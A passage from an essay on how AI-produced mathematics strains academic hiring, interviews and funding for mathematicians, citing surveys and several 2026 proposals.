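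If a department will hire someone for their papers alone, the only stable outcome in the model is that nobody studies deeply, even with a better interview. Both groups may find deep study worth the effort if the department is willing to hire people who pass the interview with few papers. The model treats each applicant separately, so it leaves out competition for a fixed number of posts, which probably adds to the pressure to publish.

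Several proposals try to reduce that pressure. Pal and Park describe a working group in theoretical computer science that wants committees to review at most three works per applicant and to hold "chalk talks", in which applicants explain technical work at a blackboard. The three-work limit makes publishing many papers less useful, but someone who has written 30 papers with AI can still submit the best three.

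Interviews also take a lot of staff time. If 200 people apply for a post and three members of staff spend an hour with each of them, the department needs 600 staff hours. Most departments would interview only a shortlist, which they might still draw up using papers. Live discussion could also favour people who are confident or speak the language well over people who think slowly and carefully.

*The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) proposes that departments expect mathematicians to communicate well and contribute to human understanding, including by explaining AI-created mathematics. By contrast, in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) proposes reserving some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI. This would protect people who want to work without AI, but a committee would find it hard to check whether they do. One respondent already doubted that colleagues were honest about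 their use of AI, and a reserved post would give people another reason to hide it.

Timing is also a problem for people applying now. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, asks departments to rewrite their advertisements in the current hiring season to say which kinds of work they will reward. A student who applies to 50 departments will prepare for what most of them want, so one department can't change the incentives by itself. It might still benefit by hiring good people the others overlook.

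### Who would pay

None of these proposals creates jobs. If 100 people compete for five jobs, a better interview changes which five succeed, and the other 95 still need other work. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* separates the threat to mathematicians' careers from the threat to their purpose. Several of Etingof and Gerovitch's arguments concern the second. Society may need people to choose good questions and interpret AI's answers, but that doesn't mean anyone will pay thousands of them to do it.

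Their arguments about money are more modest. Some posts depend on endowments that donors gave for academic mathematics, and universities generally can't spend that money on anything else. These endowments protect existing posts better than they create new ones. Mathematicians could also find work in applied areas such as AI safety, and those who leave universities have historically had excellent job prospects. That is reassuring about their income, but many would no longer be doing the work they trained for.

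Teaching is the most dependable source of money. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that universities still teach in person even though excellent online lectures have been available for years, and they expect this to continue for the foreseeable future. One survey respondent feared that administrators would compare a \$40,000-a-year postdoc with \$2,000 worth of AI use for a professor. Teaching weakens that comparison, because an AI subscription doesn't teach the two courses a year that Nebraska's postdoc does.

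But teaching may not pay for research. Suppose a department has 30 mathematicians who each teach three courses a year and otherwise do research. If the university decided that AI had made their research unnecessary and asked everyone to teach six courses, it could offer the same 90 courses with 15 people. It would hire few young mathematicians for years, and those it did hire would have much less time for research. The university might also need fewer courses if students lose interest in mathematics. One respondent could no longer make a convincing case to a high school student for studying the subject.

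Governments have paid for much of mathematicians' research time until now. *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics* (2026) argues that the arrangement between scientists, government and industry that followed the Second World War has collapsed, and that this is a deeper problem than AI. If so, mathematicians will have to persuade taxpayers as well as hiring committees to value understanding, and taxpayers may wonder why they should pay people to explain proofs that an AI can explain too.

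More than half of the young mathematicians surveyed said they would no longer want a career in mathematics if "proof digestion", or helping the community understand a proof, became its main creative task, according to DeepTech. Yet understanding a field deeply was among respondents' most common reasons for doing mathematics. One respondent said reading an AI's proof wasn't the same as finding it, because "I don't know why it is correct". Others doubted that anyone would fund such work on a large scale.

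AI companies could pay for some of it, since their systems produce the proofs. One respondent suggested that they hire people to write up the results properly and credit earlier work. DeepTech reports that in October 2026 the Simons Foundation announced a \$15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic for workshops, checking AI-assisted results and developing standards. Most of the money isn't for posts, but even if all of it were, it would pay for 75 two-year postdocs at \$100,000 a year each, including overheads, and the people in them would need another job by 2029.
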